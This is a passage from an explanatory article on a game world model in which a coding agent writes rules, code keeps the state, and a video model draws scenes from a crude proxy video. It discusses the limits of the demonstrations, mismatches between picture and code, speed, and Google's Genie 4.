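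Their design gives the work to three components. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and edits programs, handles rare and difficult decisions. After the assassination, for instance, it might add a rule for street patrols. The resulting code then runs many times a second without further calls to the agent, updating positions, collisions and injuries. Finally, a video model draws the scene. Whether a sword hits is therefore a matter for the code:

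```python
def attack(attacker, target):
    if distance(attacker, target) <= attacker.reach:
        target.health -= attacker.damage
```

The state again has two parts. The executable state E includes the program itself, and the visual state V covers appearance and motion. With T for the coding agent and its code together, and G for the video model, the updates are

E′ = T(E, a), then V′ ~ G(V′ | V, E′)

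Unlike the formula for Web World Models, this one passes the previous appearance to the generative model, which should help a character keep the same face. But the agent can rewrite the code, so T is not a fixed function. Someone who has read the rules can predict what will happen only until the next revision, which may come right after something unusual happens. A list of the differences between versions would help, as it would for Pinductor's programs.

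The video model can't use the program directly, so the code has to convert the state into input the model can use. Chen and colleagues first considered text, but in their experiments with another system, LingBot-World 2.0, text combined with a separate camera control didn't specify precisely enough where things should move. A detailed 3D world would give precise control, but building it would take a lot of work and fix the appearance in advance.

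They settled on a proxy video, a crude animation that code draws from the state. Simple shapes stand for people, trees and cars, and a plain box can stand for anything unusual. Each frame records how far away every point is and what kind of object it belongs to. The frames have a quarter of the final video's width and height, so they add only a sixteenth as much visual data for the model to process. A text prompt describes the appearance and the action.

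A more detailed proxy would control the picture better, but the coding agent would have to animate more. If the proxy showed every joint of a character's body, for example, the agent would have to move each one convincingly, which current agents do not do reliably.

Chen and colleagues trained the video model MiniMax-H3 to follow such proxies, using about 5.6 hours of play from Grand Theft Auto V. They recorded the positions of objects and the camera along with the video, so every proxy frame matched a frame of the game video. They also made matching proxies for street scenes filmed from a car, to test whether real recordings could supply training data, but did not use these scenes in the training.

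### What the demonstrations leave open

Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the coding agent in their demonstrations. They gave it game code with player controls, collision handling and an update loop, and it used existing game scenes and rules as templates. They acknowledge that the prototype does not show an agent building a complete open-world game. The example of the assassinated ruler illustrates their goal rather than a result.

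The paper shows sequences of frames in which figures, scenery and camera follow the proxy closely. Two of the subjects, a flying ship and a courier made from a dandelion seed, resemble nothing in the training game, so the sequences are reasonable evidence that the video model can follow a proxy in unfamiliar scenes. On the project's website, Chen and colleagues compare their videos with those of three other systems and judge their own control to be more precise, but they report no measure of error for any of the four.

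The demonstrations also don't isolate the proxy's contribution. The printed prompts describe the camera's path and give the character's movements in great detail, often in steps of less than a second. An image model, GPT Image 2, draws the first frame to match the proxy. Running the same video model with the same prompt and first frame but no proxy would show how much the proxy adds.

A person steered each character through the crude version of the world, and the video model drew the finished scene afterwards. A misleading image therefore could not have affected anyone's decisions.

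### When the picture and the code disagree

If the video model draws a sword stroke that falls short but `attack` computes that the target is within reach, the target loses health and the player sees a miss that counts as a hit. In this design the code always determines the outcome, so the rules stay consistent but the observation is wrong. This doesn't affect a planner that reads the state directly, but a player or agent that sees only the images faces a kind of partial observability in which the observations may be false.

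This sort of disagreement can be measured because the program records what the image should show. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that combine agents and video models, gives the example of SolarRenderer, whose developers compare the movement of points and the position of edges in the finished video with those in its input. The survey also describes systems that test the program before drawing anything. EdenLive, for instance, runs each generated game with real input and repairs the errors it finds. Such tests can't detect mistakes the video model makes afterwards.

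A harder case is an image that shows something the code has no record of. The proxy for a wall might be a flat slab, and the video model might draw a ladder leaning against it. The player can't climb the ladder, because the code contains only a wall. The ladder may also be gone when the player returns, since, as Fan and colleagues note, nothing in the geometry keeps such invented details the same between visits.

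In Chen and colleagues' prototype, the video model has a very short memory for such details. It makes long videos in overlapping windows of 124 frames, or about five seconds. It generates each new window from the last 34 frames of the previous one (about 1.4 seconds), the first image, the text and the proxy. If the ladder is missing from all of these, the model can only draw it again by chance.

Chen and colleagues propose that the coding agent store any visual information that has to last and supply it again when the place or character reappears. This makes sense for details the agent chose, such as the colour of a character's mask. For the ladder, though, the agent would first have to notice it in the finished video and judge that it matters, which the paper doesn't test.

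If the agent stores the ladder in the code as something the player can climb, the video model has also, in effect, changed the rules of the world. AI Spire restricts such changes to a fixed list of effects, but no such list exists for images. Someone reading the code could find the ladder afterwards but could not have predicted it. If the agent leaves the ladder out, the code remains predictable, but the image still shows players a ladder they can't use.

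### Speed, and a purely neural alternative

The speed of systems like this is better documented than their accuracy. Chen and colleagues' prototype does not run in real time, but some similar systems do, according to figures that Fan and colleagues collected from their developers. Matrix-Game 4.0, in which a small game engine keeps the state and a video model draws it, produces 60 frames a second on one consumer graphics card and responds to a key press in 0.11 seconds. Magpie produces about 32 frames a second but takes about 1.55 seconds to respond. A planner that reads only the program's state can avoid this delay because it doesn't need the pictures.

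Google's latest world model, Genie 4, instead combines several neural networks. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page describes one that generates an explorable scene with sound, while models from the company's Gemini family interpret the prompt and plan events. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a request into steps, monitors the scene as it develops and adjusts the steps if the user intervenes. The DeepMind page mentions no program that holds the state or enforces rules.

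Genie 4 therefore has a planner that reacts to the generated images during play, which Chen and colleagues did not demonstrate. In a robotics example, the planner sends its steps to Genie 4 as text captions. Chen and colleagues found this kind of instruction too imprecise in LingBot-World 2.0, but they did not test Genie 4.

Google DeepMind lists long-term consistency as one of the model's limitations. Objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer sessions or after several complicated changes, and sessions are limited to a few minutes. Gangwar says a scene can stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. One of the page's sample prompts is for an empty rowboat on a pond. A program could store the boat's position for as long as the game runs, but a video model might still draw a different boat there after an hour.
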